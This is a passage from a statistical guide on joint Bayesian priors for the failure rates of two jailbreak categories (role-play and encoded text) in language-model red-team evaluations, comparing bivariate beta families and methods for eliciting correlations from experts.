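ρ = (α11 α00 − α10 α01) / √[(α11 + α10)(α01 + α00)(α11 + α01)(α10 + α00)]

Olkin and Trikalinos's covariance formula has s where it should have s², but their correlation formula is correct. Moschen and Carvalho (2023) give both correctly in *Bivariate beta distribution*.

The formula for ρ is the phi coefficient from the earlier discussion of outcome correlation, applied to a table of imaginary requests. In the running example, the four parameters are about 0.75, 1.25, 0.25 and 17.75:

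| | Encoded text fails | Encoded text passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play fails | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Role-play passes | 0.25 | 17.75 | 18 |
| Total | 1 | 19 | 20 |

"Fails" again means that the model produced an unsafe response. The row totals give Beta(2, 18) and the column totals give Beta(1, 19). The phi coefficient is (0.75 × 17.75 − 1.25 × 0.25)/√(2 × 18 × 1 × 19) = 13/26.2 = 0.50. It equals ρ because the covariance and both variances of the rates are the table's values divided by the same factor, s + 1, which cancels.

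The table also shows how this prior borrows information. Given θ1, the failure rate for encoded text has two independent parts. The share of role-play's successful requests on which encoded text also succeeds follows Beta(0.75, 1.25), with a mean of about 38%. The share of the remaining requests on which encoded text succeeds follows Beta(0.25, 17.75), with a mean of about 1.4%. The expected value of θ2 is therefore

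0.38 × θ1 + 0.014 × (1 − θ1)

which gives the same 8.6% as the earlier straight-line estimate when θ1 is 20%. For many joint distributions such a line is only an approximation, but here it is exact. An evaluator can check the prior by asking whether 38% and 1.4% are believable.

With unpaired counts, the cells are only a device for linking two rates. Wang and Szabo, who use the prior for two separate groups of patients, interpret the cells through potential outcomes. Each patient belongs to a cell according to whether the treatment would have harmed them in both groups, in only one, or in neither, but nobody observes which cell that is. With paired counts, the evaluator does observe the cells. Under the prior, the expected phi coefficient for two attacks on the same request equals ρ, the correlation between the rates. But an evaluator might believe that weak models do badly against both attacks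 and also that the attacks break different requests. The Olkin-Trikalinos prior cannot represent this combination of a high rate correlation and a low outcome correlation.

The joint density has no simple formula, only an integral over the unknown value of U11:

f(x, y) = (1/B) ∫ u^(α11 − 1) (x − u)^(α10 − 1) (y − u)^(α01 − 1) (1 − x − y + u)^(α00 − 1) du

where u runs from the larger of 0 and x + y − 1 to the smaller of x and y, and B is the Dirichlet's normalizing constant. Simulation is easier: draw four gamma variables, divide each by their total and add the cells.

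If the off-diagonal parameters α10 and α01 sum to 1 or less, the density becomes infinite along the line θ1 = θ2. With both means at 10% and s = 20, this happens once ρ reaches about 0.72. The prior then favours almost exactly equal rates, even if the evaluator meant only that the rates are closely related.

### What the four cells rule out

The four parameters must all be positive, and they fix five quantities: two means, two precisions and a correlation. This has two consequences.

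Both marginals must have the same prior sample size, because all four cells contribute to the total for each rate. Trick and colleagues give Beta(2, 2) and Beta(1, 1) as a pair that no choice of cells can produce. This restriction is awkward in red-teaming, because a joint prior is most useful when the evaluator knows much more about one category than the other. An evaluator with long experience of role-play attacks might want Beta(20, 180) for role-play and Beta(1, 19) for encoded text. If that experience consists of real counts, the evaluator can start with s = 20 for both and enter the old results as data. If it is only a general impression, the evaluator needs a different family of distributions.

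The means also limit the correlation. Moschen and Carvalho work out the range from the requirement that every cell be positive:

lower limit = −min[m1 m2, (1 − m1)(1 − m2)] / √[m1 m2 (1 − m1)(1 − m2)]

upper limit = [min(m1, m2) − m1 m2] / √[m1 m2 (1 − m1)(1 − m2)]

For means of 10% and 5%, ρ must lie between −0.08 and 0.69, so the evaluator's value of 0.5 is possible but 0.8 would not be. For means of 20% and 1%, the upper limit is only 0.20. The upper limit is the square root of the ratio of the smaller odds to the larger. At low failure rates, this is roughly the square root of the ratio of the smaller mean to the larger, so ρ must be below about 0.3 when the means differ tenfold.

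The correlation reaches its upper limit when no requests fall in the cell for success with encoded text alone, so that role-play succeeds on every request that encoded text does. It can go no higher because role-play would still succeed on many other requests.

Olkin and Trikalinos say their prior allows correlations from −1 to 1, which is true across all possible means. But when both rates have the same mean m, and m is below 50%, the correlation can't go below −m/(1 − m), which is −0.11 for a mean of 10%. The prior is therefore a poor choice for an evaluator who thinks that training against one kind of attack weakens the model against another.

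These limits come from the four cells, not from beta marginals in general. If θ1 ~ Beta(2, 18) and θ2 ~ Beta(1, 19) were always at the same percentile of their own distributions, their correlation would be about 0.99. An evaluator who believes the correlation is 0.8 at these means therefore holds a consistent belief, but needs a different prior to express it.

### Adding more gamma variables

Arnold and Ng (2011) introduced more flexible priors that also build the rates from gamma variables. *Bivariate Beta and Kumaraswamy Models Developed Using the Arnold-Ng Bivariate Beta Distribution* (Arnold and Ghosh, 2017) explains the general case. For each rate, a gamma variable can count toward the failures, count toward the passes or play no part, which gives nine combinations for two rates. The model omits the combination in which the variable plays no part in either rate, so it has eight variables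 and eight parameters.

Each of the other priors uses only some of the eight variables. The Olkin-Liu prior keeps one variable shared by the passes and a separate failure variable for each rate. The Olkin-Trikalinos prior keeps the four variables that appear in both rates, so the two rates have the same prior sample size. Arnold and Ghosh count 159 nontrivial versions, very few of which have a usable density formula.

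The eight-parameter prior allows positive and negative correlation and leaves the precisions free. But an evaluator who states two means, two precisions and a correlation has supplied only five numbers, which leaves three parameters undetermined. Those three affect the shape of the joint distribution in ways that few experts could judge.

The five-parameter version is

θ1 = (G1 + G3)/(G1 + G3 + G4 + G5), θ2 = (G2 + G4)/(G2 + G3 + G4 + G5)

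G5 counts toward the passes for both rates. G3 and G4 each count toward the failures for one rate and the passes for the other, which allows negative correlation. No variable counts toward the failures for both, so this version has the same weakness at low failure rates as the Olkin-Liu prior. With the evaluator's marginals, its correlation is at most about 0.04. Swapping failures and passes raises the maximum to about 0.60.

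In *Bayesian inference for a flexible class of bivariate beta distributions*, Crackel and Flegal (2018) fitted the five-parameter version to records of whether 548 households bought bacon and eggs on each of four shopping trips. The numbers of bacon and egg purchases had a correlation of 0.23. In the fitted model, G3 and G4 almost vanished, which leaves an Olkin-Liu distribution, and the correlation between the two purchase rates was 0.12. The square root of the product of the fitted means is 0.11, so the means largely determined that correlation.

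Crackel and Flegal's model underestimates the observed correlation by more than the slight amount they describe. They compare the model's correlation of 0.12 between rates with an observed correlation of 0.23 between counts from only four trips, in which chance hides much of any link between the rates. Their average simulated table gives a correlation between counts of about 0.07, less than a third of the observed value. The same family of distributions could have reached a higher correlation if they had modelled the chance of not buying each product.

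The fit was also slow. Without a density formula, Crackel and Flegal drew parameters at random, simulated a table of purchases from each draw and kept the draws whose tables resembled the real one. They needed 399,879 draws to keep 500. The extra computation comes from estimating the parameters from data. A red-team evaluator who has already fixed the parameters needs much less, because they can simulate pairs of failure rates directly and weight each pair by how probable the observed counts would be under it.

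Trick and colleagues study a six-parameter version, due to Magnussen, that allows any two beta distributions as marginals. One gamma variable counts toward the failures for both rates and another toward the passes for both, and each rate also has its own failure and pass variables. The correlation can only be positive. With the evaluator's marginals it can reach about 0.72, slightly more than the Olkin-Trikalinos prior allows.

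Trick and colleagues found two difficulties with Magnussen's distribution. The first is that his approximate formula for the covariance can be badly wrong for small parameters, and in one of their examples it implies an impossible correlation of 4/3. They replace it with an exact formula that a computer can evaluate. The second is that different shapes for the two shared variables can produce nearly the same data. With Beta(8, 8) for both rates, for example, shared shapes of 4 and 4 are hard to distinguish from shapes of 6 and 2, and the correlation is 0.48 in both cases. They remove this ambiguity by fixing the ratio of the two shared shapes, which leaves five parameters for the five quantities that an evaluator can state.

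Under this prior, unequal precisions lower the maximum correlation, because the two rates can share only as many imaginary attempts as the less precise one has. With Beta(20, 180) for role-play and Beta(1, 19) for encoded text, the rates can share at most 20 of the 200 imaginary role-play attempts, and their correlation cannot exceed 0.22.

Sarabia and colleagues also describe a four-parameter variant by El-Bassiouny and Jones that adds one extra pass variable to the Olkin-Liu prior. It matches the Beta(2, 18) and Beta(1, 19) marginals exactly, but this uses all four parameters and leaves none to adjust the correlation. The correlation is therefore fixed at about 0.07, or 0.63 if failures and passes are swapped in the construction.

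### Linking the rates in other ways

An evaluator can also choose the marginals first and link them afterwards. The Sarmanov family multiplies two independent densities by a correction:

f(x, y) = f1(x) f2(y) [1 + ω(x − m1)(y − m2)]

A positive ω makes it more likely that both rates are above their means or both are below. The marginals stay exactly as chosen, the density has a simple formula, and ρ equals ω times the product of the two standard deviations. But the bracket must not be negative anywhere, including the corner where θ1 is 100% and θ2 is zero. This limits ω, and with the evaluator's marginals, ρ can be at most 0.03.

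Other correction terms are possible, but Olkin and Trikalinos note that this family generally allows only a narrow range of correlations. Software should check that ω is within its limits. Crackel and Flegal list a correlation of 0.43 for an earlier Sarmanov model of the bacon and egg data. That is about four times the maximum that the model's marginals allow, so either ω was outside its range or the figure measures something else.

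A Gaussian copula avoids this difficulty. To sample from it, the evaluator draws two normal variables with correlation r, converts each to its percentile and takes the value at that percentile of the corresponding beta distribution. This works for any two beta marginals, whatever their prior sample sizes, and in the running example the correlation ρ between the rates can range from clearly negative to about 0.99. The parameter r differs from ρ because the conversion is nonlinear. At these low failure rates, r must be slightly more than 0.5 to give ρ = 0.5, and the evaluator has to find its value numerically. The evaluator also has to compute the posterior numerically, because multiplying the prior density by the probability of the counts does not give another distribution of the same type.

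Comparing the Olkin-Trikalinos prior with the Gaussian copula shows how much the choice of family matters. The evaluator would advise against release if θ1 is above 20% and θ2 is above 10%. The separate priors alone allow the probability that both are true to be anywhere from 1.1% to 8.3%. With the same marginals and ρ = 0.5, numerical integration gives about 4% for both families, so for this decision getting ρ right matters far more than choosing between them.

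The bivariate logit-normal prior assumes that the log-odds of θ1 and θ2 have a joint normal distribution, with two means, two standard deviations and a correlation r. Its marginals are therefore not beta. All five parameters can be set separately, which suits hierarchical models that estimate many rates together.

The main drawback of the logit-normal prior for safety work is that it gives little probability to rates close to zero. Beta(1, 19) has its highest density at zero and gives a 9% chance that encoded text fails less than 0.5% of the time. A logit-normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation gives only a 1.6% chance, because its density falls to zero as the rate approaches zero. An evaluator using it would need more clean results to become convinced that a category is very safe. The logit-normal prior also can't be converted exactly into imaginary failures and passes.

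Howard's prior, which earlier linked the infection rates of English and Scottish cattle, is a compromise between the beta and normal approaches. It multiplies two independent beta densities by

exp{−½ [(log-odds of θ1 − log-odds of θ2)/σ]²}

This factor favours pairs of rates with similar odds. A very small σ makes the odds nearly equal, which effectively pools the categories, and a very large σ leaves the rates independent. Howard's mild version corresponds to σ = 1. Unpaired counts change only the exponents of the beta densities, so the posterior has the same form as the prior. Only its normalizing constant must be computed numerically.

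The extra factor changes the marginals, however, so they are no longer the evaluator's original beta distributions, and no simple formula connects σ with ρ. An evaluator who expects rates of 10% and 5% could make the prior favour that gap instead of equality by subtracting 0.75, the difference between the log-odds of the two rates, inside the square brackets.

### Matching the prior to the evaluator's beliefs

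For the running example, the Olkin-Trikalinos prior is the simplest one that fits. It reproduces both beta marginals, allows a correlation of 0.5, and lets the evaluator inspect its four cells as a table of imaginary requests. A Gaussian copula is a better choice if the evaluator wants to keep beta marginals but also wants different prior sample sizes or a correlation above 0.69. The Olkin-Liu prior makes sense only if the evaluator believes the correlation implied by the means.

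The choice can also depend on the number of attack categories. The Olkin-Trikalinos construction needs a cell for every combination of results, so ten categories would require 1,024 parameters. Trick and colleagues' extension of the six-parameter prior would need 110, and a logit-normal prior would need 65.

The table compares the options. The correlations are for Beta(2, 18) and Beta(1, 19), or the nearest marginals that the family allows.

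| Prior | Possible correlation | Separate prior sample sizes? | Calculation | At low failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olkin-Liu, shared passes | Fixed at 0.07 | No; nearly equal | Density formula | Almost no borrowing |
| Olkin-Liu, shared failures | Fixed at 0.90 | No; 20 and 40 here | Density formula | Very strong borrowing |
| Olkin-Trikalinos | −0.08 to 0.69 | No; always equal | Exact moments; easy to simulate | Upper limit falls as the means move apart |
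| Arnold-Ng, five parameters | Up to 0.04, or 0.60 with failures and passes swapped | Only partly | Simulation | Depends on which outcome is called a failure |
| Arnold-Ng, eight parameters | Positive or negative | Yes | Simulation | Flexible, but with three parameters too many to elicit |
| Magnussen, six parameters | 0 to 0.72 | Yes, but unequal sizes lower the maximum | Numerical covariance; easy to simulate | Works if the precisions are similar |
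| Sarmanov, linear correction | Up to 0.03 | Yes | Density formula | Almost no borrowing |
| Gaussian copula | Negative to 0.99 | Yes | Numerical | Keeps the beta shape near zero |
| Bivariate logit-normal | Wide range, positive or negative | Yes | Numerical | Gives little chance to rates very close to zero |
| Howard's dependent prior | Positive; set indirectly through σ | Yes, approximately | Same form after unpaired counts; numerical constant | Pulls the odds together unless shifted |

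## Eliciting the averages, the precision and the correlation

The Olkin-Trikalinos prior needs four numbers from the evaluator: a mean for each failure rate, one prior sample size and a correlation. The running example has taken them as given, but in practice they come from elicitation, which means questioning people who know the models and turning their answers into the parameters of a prior. It makes sense to settle each rate separately before asking about the correlation, because people need an estimate for encoded text before they can say how far new information about the role-play rate would change it.

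Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Prior knowledge elicitation*, trace research on methods for eliciting priors to a 1967 paper by Winkler and find that few people who build Bayesian models use them. They attribute this partly to methods that handle only one parameter at a time and software that does not connect to ordinary modelling tools. Neither problem matters much for two failure rates, because the calculations fit on one page.

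### Each rate alone

The evaluator first has to word the question so that every expert estimates the same quantity, for example, "If we made a very large number of role-play attempts with requests from the agreed list, what share would produce an unsafe response?" Each expert then gives a low, a middle and a high value. The expert should think the true rate has a 5% chance of being below the low value, an even chance of being above or below the middle value, and a 5% chance of being above the high value.

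Suppose the expert answers 2%, 9% and 23%. Werner, Bedford and colleagues (2017), in *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling*, a review of the field, give a formula due to Pearson and Tukey that turns such answers into a mean:

mean = 0.63 × middle value + 0.185 × (lowest + highest)

This gives 10.3%. For the standard deviation, the width of the range divided by 3.25 gives a first approximation of 6.5 percentage points, and a correction for skewness raises it to 6.6. The prior sample size follows from the formula for the variance of a beta distribution:

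s = mean × (1 − mean)/(standard deviation)² − 1

The result is about 20, so the expert's belief is close to Beta(2, 18). The R package *bayprior* (2026) does the same conversion. For example, it returns Beta(7.6, 14.1) for a mean of 35% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. It can also fit a beta distribution directly to an expert's quantiles.

Some experts find it easier to draw their beliefs. In the roulette method, they stack chips in bins to build a histogram of where the true rate might be. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (2017) prefers this to asking for quartiles because experts find it more intuitive. Low failure rates need narrow bins. If each bin covered ten percentage points, an expert whose belief about encoded text was Beta(1, 19) would put 86% of the chips in the first bin.

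Asking for a "best guess" is risky at low rates because the expert could give the mean, the median or the mode, which can be quite different. Beta(1, 19), for example, has a mean of 5%, a median of 3.6% and a mode of zero. If an expert says 5% and means the median, a distribution of the same general shape would be Beta(1, 13.5), which has a mean of 6.9%. Predicted counts have a similar problem. Werner and colleagues describe work from the 1980s in which Chaloner and Duncan asked experts for the most likely number of cases in each category of an imagined sample. For encoded text, the most likely number of failures is zero however many attempts the expert imagines, so the answer reveals little about the mean.

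Imaginary samples are more useful for the precision. *Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities* (2013) describes a medical system whose experts gave ranges for how often a symptom occurs with a disease. Its developers assumed odds of two to one that the true frequency was inside the range. Under that assumption, an answer of 30–40% carries as much information as 91 observed cases, 32 of them with the symptom. After 19 new cases, seven of them with the symptom, the estimate moved only from 35% to 35.5%.

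The evaluator can also invent some data and ask how far they would change the expert's mind. If the expert starts at m1 and moves to r1 on hearing of k failures in n attempts, then

s = n × (k/n − r1)/(r1 − m1)

An expert who raises their estimate of the failure rate from 10% to 15% after imagining four failures in 20 attempts has a prior sample size, s, of 20. One who raises it only to 12% has an s of 80. The imagined test should be about as large as s is expected to be, because with a much larger test a small rounding error in the answer changes s a great deal. For example, if the expert starts from 10% and imagines 20 failures in 100 attempts, an answer of 17% implies an s of 43, while 19% implies an s of 11.

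Asking for the precision in two ways also helps detect overconfidence, the tendency to give ranges that are too narrow. Halving the width of the range roughly quadruples the prior sample size, here from 20 to 83. Twenty failures in 100 real attempts would then raise the estimate for role-play to 15.5% instead of 18.3%. Another common bias is anchoring, in which people start from the first number they hear and adjust too little. A facilitator who opens by saying that the last model failed 10% of the time will hear many answers near 10%. Asking for the lowest and highest believable rates before the middle value helps with both biases.

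### More than one expert

The most widely used protocol for groups is SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, developed by Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley. Its documents, templates and software are meant to let even an untrained facilitator run a competent session. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a review of elicitation for clinical trials, found that more than half of the publications used some version of SHELF.

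*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) sets out the steps. The experts first receive training in probability, then declare any interest in the result and describe their expertise and the evidence they are relying on. In red-teaming, declaring interests matters if some of the experts work for the model's developer. Each expert makes judgements alone, the facilitator fits a distribution to each set of answers, and the group discusses the differences. Finally, the group agrees on what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion and seeing all the evidence. Imagining this observer lets the experts settle on one distribution without giving up their own opinions.

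One confident person can still dominate a group discussion. The alternative is to combine the experts' separate answers mathematically, weighting them equally or by past accuracy. In Cooke's classical method, the facilitator measures accuracy with seed questions, whose answers the facilitator knows but the experts do not. An evaluator could base these questions on unpublished results from an older model. However, accuracy on single quantities may be a poor guide to accuracy on correlations. Werner and colleagues cite a rainfall study in which different experts did best on the two tasks.

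Averaging distributions can also create a correlation that no expert believes in. Suppose one expert expects failure rates of 5% and 2%, another expects 15% and 8%, and each treats the two rates as independent with a prior sample size of 20. An equal mixture of their distributions has means of 10% and 5% and a correlation of 0.33. This correlation is reasonable if the evaluator does not know which expert is right, because many role-play failures would favor the second expert's distribution and so raise the estimate for encoded text too. But the evaluator should not then adjust ρ again for the same disagreement.

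### Three ways to ask about the link

The direct question is "What is the correlation between the two failure rates?" The expert has to understand that this means the rate correlation, since people who work with individual transcripts may think of the outcome correlation instead.

A concordance question asks for a frequency instead of a correlation coefficient: "Imagine picking two models at random a hundred times. How often would the one with the higher role-play failure rate also have the higher encoded-text failure rate?" *Application and Evaluation of an Expert Judgment Elicitation Procedure for Correlations* used this form to ask about pupils' cognitive potential and their performance at school. The sample question in Werner and colleagues compares the two variables with each other within a single draw, which does not match their formula, so copying the school version is safer.

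A related question asks for the probability that both rates are above their medians or both below. If a normal copula links the rates, the two questions have the same answer, c, and the copula's correlation is

r = sin[π × (c − 0.5)]

An answer of 50 in 100 means no correlation, and 67 in 100 means a correlation of 0.5. The evaluator's Olkin-Trikalinos prior also gives a value close to 67 in 100. The answer has to be fairly precise, because 60 in 100 implies a correlation of 0.31 and 70 in 100 implies 0.59.

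The third approach is to ask for a revised estimate after hypothetical data: "You expect encoded-text attacks to succeed 5% of the time. Suppose we tried 100 role-play attacks on this model and 20 succeeded. What would you now expect for encoded text?" Answering requires no knowledge of correlation, and the evaluator will use the prior to make this same judgement once real results arrive.

### How well people judge dependence

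Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, compared six methods of assessing dependence in two experiments. According to Werner and colleagues, the participants were business students with some statistical training, and the pairs of variables included height and weight, two individual shares, and a share and a stock-market index. Asking directly for the correlation gave the most accurate and least variable answers, and participants found it easier than the other methods.

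Concordance questions were reasonably accurate and rarely produced impossible answers. Conditional probability questions, such as the chance that one quantity is above its median given that the other is, ranked fourth of the six methods for accuracy and among the worst for consistency. Joint probability questions were the least accurate, and the answers often implied impossible correlations. Under a normal copula with a correlation of 0.5, the concordance question and the conditional question about medians have the same correct answer, two in three, so the difference in performance comes from how people handle the wording.

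A verbal scale also did well. Participants chose a point from 1 ("very strong negative") to 7 ("very strong positive"), and the researchers converted it to a correlation by subtracting four and dividing by three. The scale is coarse, since its only positive values are 0.33, 0.67 and 1, but it could be a useful first question for experts who dislike numbers.

Asking experts directly for a correlation has been criticised. Werner and colleagues cite work by Gokhale and Press, who found that even trained statisticians had difficulty judging correlations from scatterplots. Werner and colleagues also describe a study in which 14 experts judged how sulphur dioxide emissions relate to fine particles in the air. The three most accurate experts had assessed correlations directly, but the group that answered conditional questions was more accurate on average. The two groups worked from different versions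 of the model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the question type.

The closest test of the revised-estimate question is an experiment by Revie and colleagues, also in the review. Experts judged pairs such as male and female life expectancy in the same country. In the most accurate of the five methods, they said how their expectation for one quantity would change if the expectation for the other rose, and gave a range for the first assuming they knew the second. None of the answers given with this method were inconsistent. Revising an estimate after learning the other quantity's true value worked about as well as stating a correlation. Asking how much an expert's uncertainty would shrink worked badly, producing many zero or negative correlations for quantities that were all positively related. Werner and colleagues elsewhere list the same experiment as evidence that stating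 a correlation directly is the most accurate method, which conflicts with their description of its results.

The participants in these experiments judged familiar and mostly simple pairs, so they could draw on everyday experience. Few people have comparable experience of how failure rates vary together across language models. Holzhauer, Hampson and colleagues (2022) provide more encouraging evidence in *Eliciting judgements about dependent quantities of interest*. They extended SHELF to related quantities and tried it at a workshop on an asthma drug, using both conditional questions and the concordance question about medians. The experts gave their judgements before the main trials finished, and the final results agreed well with them. This was a single drug programme, so the agreement may be partly due to luck.

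Experts in another applied study, *Elicitation of Rank Correlations with Probabilities of Concordance*, found concordance questions accessible, but some had trouble comparing two randomly chosen buildings when they knew only one thing about them. The study suggests fixing a third property, such as the buildings' age. An evaluator could similarly ask about two models from the same developer and generation, but the answer would describe a different correlation. If the strength of a developer's safety training affects both rates, comparing only models from the same developer removes some of the correlation the prior is meant to capture.

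The evidence favours using more than one question. Clemen and colleagues found that averaging a person's answers from several methods can improve accuracy. Winkler and Clemen (2004) found that adding experts and adding methods both help, with diminishing returns. Suppose the evaluator states a correlation of 0.6, answers 65 in 100 to the concordance question and revises the encoded-text estimate to 7.5%. These answers imply correlations of 0.60, 0.45 and 0.41, which average 0.49.

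### From a revised estimate to the four cells

The revised-estimate question suits the Olkin-Trikalinos prior especially well because of the exact straight line that links θ1 to the expected value of θ2. Both rates have the same prior sample size, so it cancels from the ratio of their standard deviations, and the slope of the line gives ρ directly:

ρ = slope × √[m1(1 − m1)/(m2(1 − m2))]

To find the slope, the evaluator divides the change in the estimate for B by the change in the estimate for A. Twenty failures in 100 attempts move the role-play estimate from 10% to 18.3%, a change of 8.33 percentage points. If the expert raises the encoded-text estimate from 5% to 8.0%, the slope is 3.0/8.33 = 0.36. The square root is 1.376, so ρ is 0.50. (The slope for a correlation of exactly 0.5 is 0.363.)

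Dividing by ten points would be a mistake, because it treats the test as if it had shown that θ1 was exactly 20%. That would give a slope of 0.30 and a ρ of 0.41. The result also depends on the prior sample size. If overconfidence had raised that size to 83, the same test would move the role-play estimate by only 5.5 points, and the expert's answer of 8.0% would imply a ρ of 0.76. The evaluator should therefore ask for revised estimates of both rates and check that the one for role-play is near 18%.

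Wang and Szabo give a direct solution for the cells. The first is

α11 = s × [m1 m2 + ρ√(m1 m2 (1 − m1)(1 − m2))]

With the evaluator's values, this is 20 × [0.005 + 0.5 × 0.0654] = 0.754. The other cells follow by subtraction:

α10 = s × m1 − α11 = 2 − 0.754 = 1.246

α01 = s × m2 − α11 = 1 − 0.754 = 0.246

α00 = 20 − 0.754 − 1.246 − 0.246 = 17.754

The expert can check the result without looking at the parameters. For each of four values of ρ, the table gives the prior and the estimate for encoded text after 20 failures in 100 role-play attempts and after no failures in 100.

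| ρ | Both fail | Only role-play fails | Only encoded text fails | Neither fails | Encoded text after 20 in 100 | Encoded text after 0 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 1.900 | 0.900 | 17.100 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.362 | 1.638 | 0.638 | 17.362 | 6.2% | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.754 | 1.246 | 0.246 | 17.754 | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.65 | 0.950 | 1.050 | 0.050 | 17.950 | 8.9% | 1.1% |

The last two columns test whether the expert's beliefs fit the straight line. Twenty failures raise the role-play estimate by 8.33 points and a clean test lowers it by the same amount, so the estimate for encoded text should also move equally in both directions. This prior cannot represent the beliefs of an expert who would raise the encoded-text estimate to 8% after the bad result but lower it only to 4% after the good one. An expert could believe this because many role-play failures might suggest weak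 safety training in general, while a clean result might mean only that the developer had patched role-play.

Asking for failures per thousand attempts is better than asking for a whole percentage because it reduces rounding error, and each percentage point in the revised estimate changes ρ by about 0.17. An expert who anchors on the original 5% will revise the estimate too little, which makes ρ too low.

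*Decision-making with multiple correlated binary outcomes in clinical trials* (Kavelaars, Mulder and Kaptein, 2019) starts from the cells instead, setting each parameter to the prior sample size multiplied by the expected share of cases in that cell. The evaluator could ask, "Of 100 requests that role-play breaks, how many would encoded text also break?" An answer of 38 puts 3.8% of all requests in the first cell and again gives a ρ of about 0.5. But this question is about outcome correlation. If the answer differs greatly from the one implied by the revised estimate, the expert probably needs a different prior.

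### When the answers do not fit together

An expert can give sensible answers that no Olkin-Trikalinos prior matches. The answers may imply different prior sample sizes for the two rates, or a ρ outside the range that the means allow. In the running example, any revised estimate above about 9.2% for encoded text implies a ρ above the upper limit of 0.69. The evaluator should first show the expert what the answers imply and ask again, since the expert may have misunderstood a question.

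If the conflict remains, Moschen and Carvalho offer a sequence of compromises. When the means and the correlation matter most, they keep both means and the correlation, and choose a single prior sample size, s, that matches the two variances as closely as possible. They set s + 1 to the average of the two values implied by the expert's answers. This can badly overstate what the expert knows about the less familiar category. With prior sample sizes of 200 for role-play and 20 for encoded text, the compromise is 110. Ten clean encoded-text attempts would then lower the estimate from 5% to only 4.6%, whereas under the expert's own prior it would fall to 3.3%.

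For safety work, the smaller of the two sample sizes is a better default. The developers of the medical system described earlier also chose the smallest when an expert's ranges for several responses implied different sizes. Any real counts from earlier role-play tests can still be added as data.

When ρ is out of range, Moschen and Carvalho suggest a numerical search. One version holds the means fixed and adjusts the rest. For an expert who wants a correlation of 0.8, it raises ρ to the limit of 0.69 and reduces the cell for "only encoded text fails" to zero. Under that prior, encoded text can never have a higher failure rate than role-play, which is a much stronger claim than the expert made. The other version, from Olkin and Trikalinos, minimizes the total squared error in the means, variances and correlation. An error of 0.1 in a correlation adds far more to that total than an error of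 one percentage point in a mean, so to reach a correlation of 0.8, the search would change the means from 10% and 5% to about 9% and 6%. The same cell would again shrink almost to zero.

Switching to a Gaussian copula is usually better than accepting either result. *Multivariate normal copula*, a guide to the SHELF software, shows how to build one from two fitted beta distributions and a concordance probability. Its example uses a probability of 0.8, which corresponds to a copula correlation of 0.81. Evaluators who prefer the revised-estimate question can try different copula correlations until the simulated answer matches the expert's. Clemen and Reilly (1999), who proposed building decision models this way, acknowledge that the approach depends on experts judging correlations reliably.

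A more flexible family will not fit every set of answers. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* describes experts on ice sheets who answered one question about medians and another about extreme values. Some answers implied no dependence around the median but strong dependence in the extremes, and in some cases none of the five copula families in the study could match both. A similar conflict may arise with the two-rate prior if an expert thinks that failure rates are unrelated for ordinary models but that a model with no working safeguards would fail in both categories. A mixture of two priors, one for each kind of model, would express that belief more directly than any single value of ρ.

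### Results from earlier models

If an evaluator has tested many models in both categories, their results can replace or check the experts' judgements. However, when each category has its own requests, the correlation between the observed failure rates across models underestimates the correlation between the true rates. Observed rates vary across models partly because the true rates differ and partly because each test is a small sample. The sampling variation is unrelated between the categories, so it increases both variances without increasing the covariance.

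Suppose the true rates vary across models as the evaluator's prior describes, with s = 20. With n attempts per category, the variance of the observed rates is larger than the variance of the true rates by a factor of 1 + s/n, so

observed correlation = ρ × n/(n + s)

With 50 attempts per category, a true correlation of 0.5 appears as 0.36 on average, and with ten it appears as 0.17. If the categories have different numbers of attempts, the average observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by a factor of √[n1/(n1 + s) × n2/(n2 + s)]. To correct an observed correlation, the evaluator divides it by this factor, using the effective number of attempts after any adjustment for clustering.

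The correction is wrong for paired counts, where testers try the same requests in both categories, because the sampling errors are then correlated too. Under the Olkin-Trikalinos prior, these errors have the same correlation as the true rates, so the observed correlation is already about 0.5, and dividing it by 0.71 would raise it to 0.7. In general, the evaluator has to subtract the part of the covariance that comes from shared requests, which requires all four cells of each model's table.

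Sampling noise also distorts the prior sample size. In the same example with 50 attempts, the observed role-play rates have a standard deviation of 7.7 percentage points, while the true rates have one of 6.5. Putting the larger figure into the formula for s gives 14 instead of 20. If V is the observed variance, the corrected variance is

[n × V − m(1 − m)]/(n − 1)

With few models, the corrected variance can be negative. This means that the differences between models are no larger than chance would produce, but the evaluator should not choose an infinite prior sample size because of it.

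The small number of models is a larger problem. With 12 models and an observed correlation of 0.5, the usual method, based on Fisher's transformation, gives a 95% interval of about −0.10 to 0.83. Narrowing it to 0.28–0.67 would take about 57 models. Correcting for noise makes these intervals wider. The method also assumes that the models are independent and that their rates are roughly normally distributed, but several versions of one developer's model are not independent, and low failure rates are strongly skewed.

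Results from a dozen models are therefore too few to determine whether ρ is 0.2 or 0.65, though they can rule out some extreme values. The observed correlation is better treated as one estimate among several than put straight into the prior. An evaluator with enough computing time can fit a hierarchical model, which estimates the means, the variation between models and the correlation together, and carries the uncertainty in each into the prediction for a new model. With so few models, the result will still depend heavily on the prior for ρ, so the experts' judgement still matters.

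### How much an old result should count

The evaluator often has results from only one or two close predecessors. The simplest way to use them is a power prior, which Mikkola and colleagues list among the methods for borrowing from historical data. It raises the probability of the old data to a power w between 0 and 1, which for pass/fail counts means multiplying every count by w. An old attempt can therefore count for anything from nothing (w = 0) to as much as a new one (w = 1).

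Suppose testers tried 400 requests on the previous model, each as both role-play and encoded text. Both attacks succeeded on 15 requests, only role-play on 25, only encoded text on 5 and neither on 355. Multiplying these counts by a weight of 0.05 gives 0.75, 1.25, 0.25 and 17.75, almost exactly the evaluator's prior. So a prior worth 20 attempts may represent a large test of a model that the evaluator considers only loosely similar to the new one.

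These counts are much better evidence for the means than for ρ. Their phi coefficient of 0.5 measures the correlation between outcomes within one model. Estimating ρ, the correlation between the two rates across models, requires at least two models and in practice many more.

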